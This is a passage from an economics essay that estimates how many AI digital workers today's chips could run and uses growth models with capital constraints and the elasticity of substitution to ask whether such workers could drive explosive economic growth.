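A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours processes the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's daily output equal to 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may accomplish less than a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also made an estimate using tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, so an eight-hour day would take 0.8–8 million. At that rate, OpenAI's output would equal 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

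Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. The interval is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much human work a token is worth. The brain method, which divides the same hardware's computing speed by 10^15 FLOP per second, gives only about 116,000 workers. (Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures imply about 60 times.) A factor of three in that gap arises because the brain method assumes a 24-hour working day and the token method an eight-hour one.

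The remaining factor of 20 comes from how little computation GPT-5 needs for the tasks it can do. It uses between 8 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^18 FLOP for eight one-hour software tasks, whereas a brain at 10^15 FLOP per second would perform 3 × 10^19 in eight hours, or 6 to 360 times as much. The brain estimate may therefore overstate the cost of digital workers. But the gap could also come from selecting tasks that suit the model, just as a pocket calculator uses much less computation than a brain to multiply two numbers. The comparison excludes tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do with any amount of computation.

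The token method also gives a build cost. If 480,000 H100-equivalents run 7 million workers, each runs about 15. At $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the data centre, c would be about $3,400, well below the $6,700 threshold. Across the interval, c would range from about $80 to $60,000. The central estimate favours explosive growth, provided the remaining tasks need no more tokens than the ones AI can already do.

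### The count in 2026

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from the 1.1 million used in the digital-worker estimate. At the same ratio of workers to chips, it could run about 11 million digital workers.

Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were operating. If everyone used chips the way OpenAI did, those 16 million could run about 100 million digital workers, with an interval from 6 million to more than 4 billion. The top of that interval exceeds the world's roughly 3.5 billion human workers. By the brain method, the same chips at 40% use could run about 13 million digital workers. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips alone could run 10 million in early 2026. Erdil and Besiroglu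 had put the limit for all the world's computing hardware at perhaps 100 million.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides another check by modelling how fast existing chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. It covers the 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It then adjusts the result to match measured speeds, which fall well short of the chips' specifications because moving data in and out of memory often takes longer than the arithmetic.

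The result depends heavily on how much text the model reads before it writes. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is more typical of an AI agent working on a large software project, they could produce only 500 million. At 0.8–8 million tokens per working day, that would equal about 5–54 million digital workers. With 25,000 tokens of input, the range is 65–650 million workers.

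So the world could plausibly run tens or hundreds of millions of AI workers today on the tasks AI can do. Counts based on arithmetic speed may understate how fast that capacity is growing. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic.

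### Cheap tokens and expensive tasks

The price of AI work appears to be falling fast. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If c fell at even the slowest of these rates, every build cost in the table above would drop below $6,700 within a year and a half.

However, a firm replacing an employee pays for finished work. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1–10, compared with $50–100 for a software engineer. If half of its attempts fail and an engineer spends ten minutes checking each one, a finished task takes on average two attempts and 20 minutes of the engineer's time, which costs $19–53 altogether. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the cost would fall only to about $17–35. Nearly all of that would be the engineer's time, so further large savings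 would mostly have to come from systems reliable enough to need less checking.

Firms also use more tokens as prices fall. Epoch AI's crunch analysis mentions reports that Apple lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or roughly 1 million output tokens per person per day. By the token method, an Apple engineer at the limit has between 0.6 and 6 digital workers, and an average Meta employee has between 0.1 and 1.2. Some of those tokens surely go on failed attempts, duplicated work and text that nobody reads, so token counts give only a rough upper limit on how many people the systems could replace.

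Longer tasks also make each token more expensive. On the same chips, an agent's 128,000-token requests yield a fortieth of the output of 8,000-token requests. A system that moved from answering questions to working on a month-long project could therefore need much more hardware per token, even as the price of answering questions kept falling. The price falls of 9 to 900 times a year are good evidence that any fixed task becomes cheap soon after AI can do it, but weak evidence about the price of a complete worker, because people keep adding harder tasks to what they expect the systems to do.

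### How much digital workers add to growth

A small digital workforce adds little to total labour however quickly it grows, and output grows only α times as fast as labour if technology and capital stay the same. If there are H human workers and N digital workers, and only the digital ones are increasing, total labour grows at N's share of labour times N's growth rate. So digital workers add

$$\alpha\,\frac{N}{H+N}\,g_N$$

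to the growth rate of output, where g_N is the growth rate of the digital workforce.

Trammell and Korinek start from 10 million brain-equivalents in early 2026 and a stock of Nvidia chips that has doubled about every ten months for six years, a continuous growth rate of 0.83 per year. The table extends this trend, assuming that each brain-equivalent does the work of one average human and that 3.5 billion humans work.

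| Year | Digital workers | Share of labour | Added to output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 10 million | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Early 2028 | 53 million | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Early 2030 | 280 million | 7% | 4% |
| Early 2031 | 640 million | 15% | 9% |
| Early 2032 | 1.5 billion | 30% | 17% |
| Early 2033 | 3.4 billion | 49% | 29% |
| Early 2034 | 7.8 billion | 69% | 40% |

AI workers have a negligible effect on output today, and this would be true even if software could already do every job. Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion about the 7 million AI workers in its estimate, but adds that they would matter far more if they all worked on AI research, because the leading AI companies have only about 10,000 employees.

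On this trend, digital workers would reach parity with human workers after about seven years, and growth would become explosive at almost the same time. Four years into the trend, digital workers would still be adding only four percentage points, so a lack of visible acceleration in the late 2020s would be little evidence against the argument.

The date of parity depends only weakly on how much computation each worker needs. If the chips could run ten times as many workers as the brain method implies, parity would come less than three years earlier, because ten times is only about 3.3 doublings. The growth rate of computing capacity matters just as much. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that pace parity would take about five years. But it also estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold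 a year since 2024. The total can't keep growing faster than the additions to it, so six or seven years is the better guess if software doesn't improve. If the computation needed per worker also halved every year, parity would take about four years.

Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's data, a rate of $240 billion a year. If performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, spending would have to grow by 54% a year to keep the stock of computing power doubling every ten months. Spending would reach about $5 trillion a year by early 2033, roughly 4% of today's world output, not counting servers, buildings or robots.

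## Growth while machines and buildings lag behind

If a rich country added digital workers faster than factories, each worker would have less capital to work with, but it would take years for a shortage to appear and slow growth. This is because workers there already have far more capital than is best for cheap digital workers. American workers have about $389,000 of capital each, 60 times the $6,400 that is best for digital workers costing $15,000.

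At first, a dollar spent on digital workers would add $5.19 a year to output, compared with less than nine cents for a dollar of ordinary capital. Investors seeking the highest return would therefore spend all their savings on digital workers until the two returns were equal, which would take a 60-fold rise in total labour. They wouldn't be buying new factories until then, so a limit on how fast people can build factories would not slow growth.

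This reasoning uses the Cobb-Douglas production function throughout, so extra workers always add output, however crowded they are.

### A sixty-fold workforce with no new capital

Erdil and Besiroglu don't trace this path, so the figures here are new calculations using their equations and their 2019 US data, with a saving rate of 20%.

Suppose that ordinary capital never changes and that people spend all their savings on digital workers. Output then depends only on labour, so if Y₀ and L₀ are output and labour at the start,

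$$\frac{dL}{dt}=\frac{sY}{c},\qquad Y=Y_0\left(\frac{L}{L_0}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Let k = sY₀/(cL₀), the number of digital workers that the first year's savings could buy for each existing worker. In the example, $4 trillion buys 267 million digital workers for a workforce of 180 million, so k is 1.48. Solving the two equations gives

$$\frac{Y}{Y_0}=\bigl(1+(1-\alpha)kt\bigr)^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)},\qquad g=\frac{\alpha k}{1+(1-\alpha)kt}.$$

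Output rises as a power of time instead of exponentially. With a labour share of 0.7, the exponent is 7/3, so output eventually grows a little faster than the square of the time elapsed. The growth rate falls every year because the savings that fund new workers grow only as fast as output, while the workforce grows faster.

The growth rate starts at 1.04 a year, and output rises about 2.4-fold in the first year. After three years output is seven times its initial level and the growth rate is 0.44. The rate stays above 0.3 for 5.5 years, by which time output has grown 18-fold. Labour has by then grown 62-fold, to about 11 billion workers, who share the original $70 trillion of capital.

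That is also roughly when the economy reaches the best mix. The timing makes sense because the two returns are equal at the best mix, so growth is the same whether the next dollar buys a worker or a machine. The growth rate with frozen capital therefore equals the rate the economy could sustain if capital were freely available, which is 0.30 for these numbers. For about the first five and a half years, then, an economy that can't build capital grows as fast as one whose investors could build it but prefer digital workers.

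Once t is large, the growth rate is close to 2.33/t, whatever the saving rate and the build cost. So if capital never grows, explosive growth (at least 30% a year) can't last longer than 2.33/0.3, or 7.8 years. Cheaper digital workers increase output enormously during that period but extend it only slightly.

| Build cost | Growth rate at the start | Years above 0.3 if chips never wear out | Output by then | Years above 0.3 if a third wear out each year | Output by then |
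|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 3.11 | 7.0 | 235-fold | 4.9 | 61-fold |
| $15,000 | 1.04 | 5.5 | 18-fold | 3.1 | 5.2-fold |
| $30,000 | 0.52 | 3.3 | 3.6-fold | 1.3 | 1.6-fold |

Growth starts above 0.3 as long as a digital worker costs no more than about $52,000 to build. In the long run, an economy that saves 20% and replaces its chips every three years can sustain explosive growth only if digital workers cost no more than about $6,700. Explosive growth "for some time" is therefore possible with much more expensive hardware than lasting explosive growth, which is the best evidence for Erdil and Besiroglu's claim. The most extreme figures deserve little trust, however. With the 235-fold rise, 440 billion digital workers would share one country's equipment, with about $160 worth each.

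The formula for g includes the exponent but not the size of the capital stock, so the whole growth path depends on the labour share staying at 0.7 even when there are so many workers per unit of capital.

### From the United States to the world

The threshold for explosive growth applies to world output, and the world is much poorer than the United States. World output is about $125 trillion a year and there are about 3.5 billion workers, so the average worker produces about $36,000. If a $15,000 digital worker adds no more than the average human worker worldwide, saving at the same rate pays for only 0.48 digital workers per existing worker in the first year. Growth starts at 33% a year and falls below 30% within ten months. If a digital worker costs more than about $17,000 to build, growth is never explosive.

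Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation assumes that digital workers are as productive as the average American worker. If they are that productive everywhere, and the world has about as much capital per dollar of output as the United States, the world's growth path is the same as the American one. Digital workers may be that productive everywhere in software engineering, which people can do in one country for customers in another. This is less likely in nursing or building, where output also depends on local hospitals, roads and courts. Average productivity probably lies between these two cases, so 5.5 years is an optimistic figure for the world even before allowing for chips wearing out.

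### Wear on chips, wear on buildings

If a third of the digital workers wear out each year, growth stays above 0.3 a year for 3.1 years instead of 5.5, and output rises about fivefold instead of 18-fold. By the end of the 3.1 years, labour has grown only about 11-fold, so each worker still has around $37,000 of capital, nearly six times as much as in the best mix of capital and labour. Explosive growth ends because a growing share of savings goes to replacing worn-out chips, and building factories faster would not extend it.

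Because chips wear out, output eventually stops rising if capital is frozen. The AI workforce can grow only until a year's savings just replace the chips lost that year, which happens when output is about 33 times its initial level. Improving technology would keep output growing. In Trammell and Korinek's derivation, the long-run growth rate of an economy with a fixed factor equals the growth rate of technology divided by that factor's share of output. If capital is the fixed factor, with a share of 0.3, and productivity A rises 1.4% a year, output would grow 4.7% a year.

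Ordinary capital also wears out, and the assumption of a frozen stock leaves out the cost of replacing it. If 5% of the $70 trillion stock wears out each year, replacing it costs $3.5 trillion, while total savings at the start are $4 trillion. An economy that replaced all of it would have $0.5 trillion left for digital workers in the first year and would start growing at 13%.

If chips lasted forever, keeping up repairs would only delay the acceleration. Growth would pass 30% after a little over a year, peak at about 46%, and stay above 30% until the middle of the eighth year. But if a third of the chips also wore out every year, growth would peak at just under 29% and never become explosive.

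Investors who cared only about returns would let old capital decay, because replacing a worn-out office earns nine cents on the dollar, less than investing in digital workers. The capital stock would then shrink by 5% a year, and growth would stay above 30% for about 2.7 years, even with chips wearing out. Real owners would probably do something between this and maintaining everything. Families will fix their roofs whatever the return on chips, and power companies have to maintain the grid, which the digital workers need. A saving rate of 20% is therefore barely enough, and a somewhat higher rate would make the result much more secure.

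### A speed limit on new capital

Now suppose that people can add to ordinary capital, but only at a maximum rate γ. They don't want more until labour has grown 60-fold, so the limit has no effect for roughly the first five and a half years. After that, it gradually comes to determine the growth rate.

The growth rate of output is a weighted average of the growth rates of its inputs:

$$g_Y=\alpha g_L+(1-\alpha)\gamma.$$

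If labour is growing faster than output, each year's savings add a smaller percentage to the workforce, so g_L falls until it equals g_Y. The equation then gives g_Y = γ. In the long run the economy grows as fast as its slowest essential input allows, unless saving is too low even for that. The digital workforce affects only the path to that growth rate and how long the economy takes to reach it.

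The approach to that limit is slow. The table gives the time since digital workers became available at $15,000 each, assuming nothing wears out.

| Maximum growth of ordinary capital | Years until growth falls to 0.30 | Years until growth falls to 0.25 | Years until growth falls to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 10% a year | 5.6 | 9.0 | 14 |
| 15% a year | 5.7 | 11.4 | 22 |

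An economy that can expand its capital by 10% a year is thus still growing at 20% a year after 14 years. By then each digital worker would have about $1,000 of equipment, so the later entries are less credible than the earlier ones. Faster construction does little to extend the period of explosive growth unless capital can grow by close to 30% a year, in which case the limit never binds.

No country with an ordinary workforce could fund a 30% expansion of its capital stock in one year. The American capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output, so expanding it by 30% while replacing the 5% that wears out would cost 122% of a year's output. If labour grew 60-fold while capital stayed fixed, output would rise so much that the same stock would be worth only a fifth of a year's output, and the same expansion would cost about 7%. Digital workers would therefore raise output enough to pay for new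 factories before factories became scarce. The remaining question is how fast people and robots can physically build them.

### Waiting for investment to pay off

Slow construction lowers these growth rates, although Erdil and Besiroglu write that investment delays cause "only a minor reduction". In the delay model from their appendix, if growth without delays would be g and the average delay is 1/η years, the growth rate becomes

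$$\lambda=\frac{\eta}{2}\left(-1+\sqrt{1+\frac{4g}{\eta}}\right).$$

When g is 0.30, an average delay of one year reduces growth to 0.24, two years to 0.21, and five years to 0.16, a cut of almost half. The effect of a one-year delay can reasonably be called minor, although it still puts growth below the explosive threshold.

Those are long-run rates in an economy where everything expands together. During the transition, delays matter in a different way, because growth without them would be much faster and the economy has no digital workers in the pipeline at the start. Adding Erdil and Besiroglu's delay to the path with frozen capital, again at $15,000 a worker and without wear, gives these results:

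- With an average delay of one year, growth passes 0.3 after about five months, peaks at 0.49 in the second year and falls below 0.3 after 5.8 years. The explosive period is almost as long as before, but output ends up nine times its initial level instead of 18.
- With an average delay of five years, growth peaks at 0.27 in the fourth year and never becomes explosive.

The claim holds if investment is delayed by one year but not by five, even if hardware lasts forever. The actual delay is between one and five years and depends mostly on construction time.

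Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that building a new factory in China typically takes 10 to 12 months, or six to nine if demand is enormous and money is not a constraint. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a comparable project takes two years or more, though a car maker can refit an existing plant in six to 10 months.

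The average delay between spending and completion is shorter than the construction time. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a study of how fast a fully automated economy could grow, points out that builders commit money gradually. In a six-month project, the first materials are tied up for six months and the last for hardly any time, so the average delay is about three months. By that reasoning, the average delay is under half a year at Chinese construction speeds and about a year at Western ones. It would approach five years only for projects that take most of a decade, such as some power stations. If the economy needs many such projects at once, the transition could still miss the threshold.

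### How fast countries have built up capital

Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as evidence that capital can grow quickly. They say Chinese output grew by about 10% a year for a sustained period and by around 15% at its peak. They argue that explosive growth would need only twice that peak rate, and that AI could help build the new capital. They don't think this is far enough beyond past experience to justify serious doubt.

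Their figures are for output rather than capital, which is what matters here, but the two moved together. China's net capital stock grew by about 9.5% a year from 1978 to 2016, or about 32-fold in total, so 10% is a reasonable estimate of what a large country can sustain with human builders. If the whole world matched that rate after the transition, long-run growth would be 10%, which would be extraordinary but only a third of the threshold.

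Whether the step from 15% to 30% is small depends on why China's growth was limited to 15%. China had high savings, cheap labour and designs for factories that other countries had already built. A world with digital workers would have these too, at a much larger scale, because output per dollar of capital would be several times higher. But China could also import machines it could not yet make and sell goods to richer customers, which the world as a whole cannot do. Catch-up growth is therefore good evidence that existing factories can be copied quickly, but weak evidence about how quickly the factories that make machines can expand everywhere at once.

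Wartime economies show how fast governments can expand production when cost hardly matters. *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*, a study of American mobilisation in the Second World War, reports that US industrial production doubled between 1939 and 1945. The chapter gives the annual growth rate as 15%, although doubling over six years implies about 12%. Military spending rose from less than 2% of national output to 40% by 1944.

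Much of that increase required no new capital. The chapter attributes the output of aircraft, tanks and landing craft to a massive conversion of existing industry and to government-funded construction. The United States was still in a depression in 1939, so many plants were idle, and manufacturing employment rose from about 10 million to more than 16 million. This is the nearest historical parallel to adding workers to a fixed stock of machines. If output depended on labour with an exponent of 0.7, 60% more workers would have raised it by about 40%, so greater use of idle plants, new equipment and better methods must have supplied the rest. Digital workers would enter an economy with less idle capacity.

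The balance between new machines and better use of old ones varied between countries. In *Machine Tools and Mass Production*, Ristuccia and Tooze (2016) counted the machine tools installed in the German and American metalworking industries between 1929 and 1944. They found that capital investment contributed more to output growth in Germany than in the United States, and that Germany had caught up in capital per worker by 1945. A country can therefore add machine tools quickly during a war, at least in an industry that the government gives the highest priority.

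Production of a single good can grow much faster than a whole economy. Denain and Rivière compared growth in the annual production of several goods before and after a sudden rise in demand. During the Second World War, growth in American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year, and growth in tank production rose from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold a year. Synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to growing 4.65-fold a year, but even with enormous government funding, building the industry from nearly nothing took four years. More recent shocks had smaller effects. Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, American and European production of artillery shells has gone from flat to growing 1.7-fold a year.

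These rates are far above 30%, but they come from sectors that could take workers, steel and buildings from the rest of the economy. American car makers could switch to building tanks because other industries kept supplying them. When every sector needs to expand at once, none can draw resources from the others, so growth depends on how fast the sectors that make machines can reproduce themselves.

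### Machines that make machines

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has tried to calculate that rate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other industry, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a tonne of aluminium, and companion tables that list the equipment and buildings each industry uses. With both sets of tables, he can calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if robots and AI systems did all the work and people reinvested everything it produced. Economists call this the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

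Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year with 2017 production methods and no new technology. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. The full calculation in *Part 1* assumes that robots cost $30,000 each. If robots and computation cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in a little over two years. Binder reports that this is in line with other estimates that assume full automation, including one by Davidson and Hadshar (2025).

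These rates of 0.5 or more are well above the 30% annual capital growth that Erdil and Besiroglu seek, so they support the view that capital need not keep growth below the explosive range. However, the rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metals, energy and construction. Today's rich economies mainly produce services and consumer goods, and have few of the machines that make machines.

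*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates how long the shift would take. It models 71 sectors of the US economy, each limited by its installed capacity and by supplies from the others. A hypothetical planner chooses investments to reach the fastest-growing mix of sectors as soon as possible while keeping consumption at today's level. According to the study, energy output is the best overall measure of the economy's size, because everything requires energy and the energy sector is slow to expand.

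Energy output takes 4.3 years to double if companies use equipment for as many hours as they do now, and 2.4 years if they run it around the clock. It doubles again within another 1.4 to 1.9 years. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. The study also found that taking apart existing capital and reusing it saved a few months at most. People need most of what exists, and houses are of little use for building a factory.

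That last finding affects how to interpret the 60-fold gap. The Cobb-Douglas calculation treats all $389,000 of assets per American worker as available to a digital worker, but a large part of those assets consists of homes, shops and offices. An AI system doing accounts, for example, doesn't need housing. The gap between existing capital and the best mix is therefore real for equipment that digital workers can use, and much smaller than 60-fold for machine tools.

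Binder's planner saves far more than any real economy, up to 90% of output after four years. The study therefore also uses fixed saving rates. If people save 20% of output, as in the earlier calculations, and equipment runs around the clock, energy output doubles in just under six years, a growth rate of about 12% a year. If they save half of output and construction takes an average of half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3, for annual growth rates of 16% and 30%.

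A simpler calculation in the same study shows why the saving rate has a limited effect on how soon the economy doubles. It assumes that investors put a fixed share of today's output each year into a separate, fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13%, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital, the total economy doubles in about five years. If they put in 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Cutting the funding by a factor of 130 slightly more than doubles the wait because the automated sector's growth compounds.

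Both kinds of model predict a period of explosive growth, but at different times. With frozen capital and Cobb-Douglas production, growth needs no new machines. It is fastest on the first day, at about 100% a year, and output doubles within ten months. In the input-output model, growth is slowest at the start and becomes explosive only after output first doubles, several years later. That explosive growth consists almost entirely of making machines.

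The results differ because the models rest on different assumptions about what extra workers can do with existing equipment. In the input-output model, factories use fixed recipes, so adding workers to a plant raises output only if the plant can run for more hours. Running everything around the clock is the largest single gain in that model and nearly halves the time to the first doubling. In the Cobb-Douglas model, workers can always find something useful to do, even when eleven billion of them share the equipment of 180 million. Binder's fixed recipes are probably too strict, because managers change their methods when labour becomes almost free. He says that letting methods change would raise the long-run growth rate considerably.

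The two models also measure growth differently. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it to GDP, because he expects the prices used in the conversion to change radically. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by measured economic output. If the world had a hundred times as many lawyers, programmers and tutors but hardly any more steel, Binder's energy figures would barely change, but measured output could be much higher. The early surge in Erdil and Besiroglu's model could therefore happen even if Binder's timetable for industry is right. It would have to come from services that need little besides computation, and it would last only as long as people kept wanting more of them.

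A shortage of robots would limit the physical part of the early surge in any case. In the input-output model, the number of robots grows from almost nothing to 20 million around the fourth year if companies run all equipment around the clock. Denain and Rivière estimated what suppliers could produce. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and current world output of reducers, the gears that turn a fast motor into a strong joint, would be enough for about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production of five to ten million a year by the end of 2030 is plausible, after a first year spent mostly on building factories. These figures assume that human engineers and workers do the building, and robots that help make more robots could raise them.

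## How far extra workers can make up for scarce capital

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly firms respond when one input becomes more expensive relative to another. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of using machines, and firms respond by giving each worker about 5% more machinery, σ is about 0.5. It is 0 in Binder's model, which uses fixed recipes, and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas form, in which every extra worker adds some output. The 5.5 years of explosive growth with frozen capital depend on σ being 1, and most of the evidence suggests that it is lower in real economies.

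### More bakers, same ovens

Suppose a bakery has three ovens that run day and night. If the owner hires more bakers, they can load the ovens faster, clean them without long stops and waste fewer loaves. They can also shape dough by hand, which frees the space taken up by the shaping machine. Each step raises output by less than the one before, until the ovens are always full and another baker adds nothing. By contrast, the Cobb-Douglas formula implies that 60 times as many bakers would produce almost 18 times as much bread.

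An economy can adjust in more ways than a bakery can. Many workplaces stand empty at night, and an office that people use for 40 of the week's 168 hours could in principle take four times as many workers, in shifts, without getting more crowded. Customers can also switch to things that need little equipment. If ovens became scarce, bread would become expensive and people might spend more on tutoring or legal advice. The σ of a whole economy includes these changes, so it can be higher than the σ of any one firm.

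### A ceiling on output

Economists usually represent a σ other than 1 with a constant-elasticity production function. If Y₀, K₀ and L₀ are output, capital and labour at the start, and technology doesn't change, then

$$\frac{Y}{Y_0}=\left[(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{K}{K_0}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\alpha\left(\frac{L}{L_0}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the labour term shrinks as labour grows. With capital frozen and an unlimited number of workers, the labour term disappears and only capital's share is left:

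$$\frac{Y}{Y_0}\to(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

When σ is 0.5 and capital's share is 0.3, the ceiling on output is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times its initial level. Jones and Tonetti report an average capital share of 0.35 for private American business since 1950, which would lower the ceiling to about 2.9 times.

An elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 makes little difference while the workforce is growing modestly. Doubling labour raises output by a factor of 1.54, compared with 1.62 in the Cobb-Douglas case. But a tenfold increase in labour raises output 2.7-fold instead of fivefold, and a 60-fold increase raises it only 3.2-fold instead of almost 18-fold. The gap widens because labour's share of output, which stays at 70% in the Cobb-Douglas case, falls to 54% when labour has doubled and to 19% when it has grown tenfold. At that point, a 1% increase in the workforce raises output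 by only about 0.2%.

A lower σ also makes new factories attractive sooner. At the start, a dollar spent on digital workers returns about 60 times as much as a dollar spent on ordinary capital. If capital stays fixed, this ratio is divided by (L/L₀)^(1/σ) as labour grows, so the two returns are equal once labour has grown by a factor of 60^σ. That factor is about 60 if σ is 1, but only about eight if σ is 0.5.

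The new calculations in the table use the same 2019 American data as the earlier ones. They assume a saving rate of 20% and digital workers that cost $15,000 each and never wear out. The last two columns are for an economy that can build ordinary capital freely once it is worth building.

| σ | Ceiling on output with frozen capital | Growth in labour before new capital is worth building | Years of growth above 0.3 | Output by then | Long-run growth rate | Long-run growth rate if digital workers were free |
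|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7-fold | 3.4-fold | 0.6 | 1.4-fold | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | 7.8-fold | 1.2 | 2.1-fold | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 17-fold | 18-fold | 2.2 | 3.6-fold | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| 1 | none | 60-fold | 5.5 | 18-fold | 0.30 | no limit |

### One year instead of five and a half

The case where σ is 0.5 is simple enough to solve by hand. Let ℓ be labour as a multiple of its starting level. Output is then ℓ/(0.3ℓ + 0.7) times its initial level. As before, k is the number of digital workers that the first year's savings could buy for each existing worker, which is 1.48 when digital workers cost $15,000. If people spend all their savings on digital workers, the growth rate of output and the time it takes to reach a given ℓ are

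$$g=\frac{0.7\,k}{(0.3\,\ell+0.7)^2},\qquad t=\frac{0.3(\ell-1)+0.7\ln\ell}{k}.$$

Growth starts at 104% a year, as in the Cobb-Douglas case, because the starting point doesn't depend on σ. It falls to 30% after a little over 14 months, when labour has grown 3.9-fold and output has roughly doubled. Investors don't want new factories until labour has grown 7.8-fold, when output is growing at only 11% a year. Faster construction would therefore not prolong the explosive period.

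Digital workers and ordinary capital then grow together, and each dollar invested in either yields 56 cents a year. People save a fifth of that, so growth continues at 11%. Each worker has about $50,000 of capital, a more familiar level than the $6,400 in the Cobb-Douglas case. For explosive growth to last, people would have to save 53% of their income.

Cheaper digital workers help surprisingly little. If they cost $30,000, growth stays above 0.3 for 13 months and output grows 1.6-fold. If they cost $5,000, growth stays above 0.3 for only ten months because the economy reaches the crowded stage sooner, although output has grown 2.6-fold by then. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the same fall in price lengthens the explosive period from 3.3 years to seven. Chips that wear out at a rate of a third a year also make little difference, shortening explosive growth from 14 months to 13.

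If σ is 0.5, even free digital workers could not sustain explosive growth in the long run. With unlimited labour, each dollar of ordinary capital would produce about 95 cents a year, 3.3 times the 29 cents it produced in 2019. If people saved and invested 20% of that, the capital stock would grow by 19% a year, and output could not keep growing faster than that. If 5% of the capital wore out each year, the limit would be 14%. With free workers and a 20% saving rate, growth of 30% a year could last only if σ were above 0.58, or above 0.60 with wear. When σ is 0.7, lasting explosive growth is possible only if digital workers cost less than about $2,800, compared with $15,000 in the Cobb-Douglas case.

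The length of the short explosive period at a σ of 0.5 also depends heavily on construction delays and on how productive digital workers are. With an average delay of one year between saving and a working data centre, growth is above 0.3 from about the fifth month to the 22nd and peaks at 0.41. With a two-year delay, growth is barely above 0.3 for about half a year. Without any delay, explosive growth lasts 14 months, but only about four if digital workers are no more productive than the world's average worker.

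If capital is frozen and output can rise only 3.3-fold, growth can't stay at 0.3 a year for more than four years, whatever the price of digital workers, because output would reach its limit by then. If companies add digital workers gradually, the same rise takes longer and growth may never be explosive.

If chip production follows its trend, the digital workforce doubles every ten months and, in the Cobb-Douglas case, adds 40 percentage points to annual growth by 2034. With a σ of 0.5, the contribution peaks at 24 points in late 2033 and then declines. With a σ of 0.7, it stays above 30 points for about three years. A difference of 0.2 in σ therefore determines whether growth becomes explosive on this path, and economists can't measure σ that precisely.

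### How economists estimate σ

Researchers can't run an experiment on a whole economy, so most of them look at how firms respond to prices. If firms add workers and machines until the last of each adds as much value as it costs, capital per worker rises by σ% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of using capital. Researchers estimate σ as the slope of that relationship across years, industries or countries. Some use only the part involving the cost of capital, some use only the part involving wages, and some fit the whole production function at once.

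In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) gathered 3,186 of these estimates from 121 published studies, the largest such collection. They argue that the average, which is 0.9 if each study counts equally, is much too high, mainly because of what researchers choose to publish. The average therefore supports the Cobb-Douglas form less well than it seems to.

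A negative σ makes no sense, so a researcher who gets one assumes something went wrong and tries another method. An estimate that is too high by the same amount looks plausible, so the researcher reports it. This raises the average published estimate, and imprecise studies are affected most. Gechert and colleagues find that estimates with larger margins of error tend to be higher, and one of their methods implies that a positive estimate is six times as likely to be published as a negative one. Correcting for this bias lowers the average to 0.5, and several different correction methods give almost the same number.

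They then estimate that a careful study would find 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that ends at 0.6. This second step depends more on judgment, because they favour studies that compare industries rather than countries and that use information about the cost of capital. Studies that rely on wages alone give estimates at least 0.2 higher. The preference for using the cost of capital is open to question. That cost is hard to measure because it depends on taxes, interest rates and expected prices, and measurement errors would tend to push estimates towards zero. The figure of 0.5 is therefore easier to defend than 0.3, and even the upper limit of 0.6 would limit output to about a sixfold increase.

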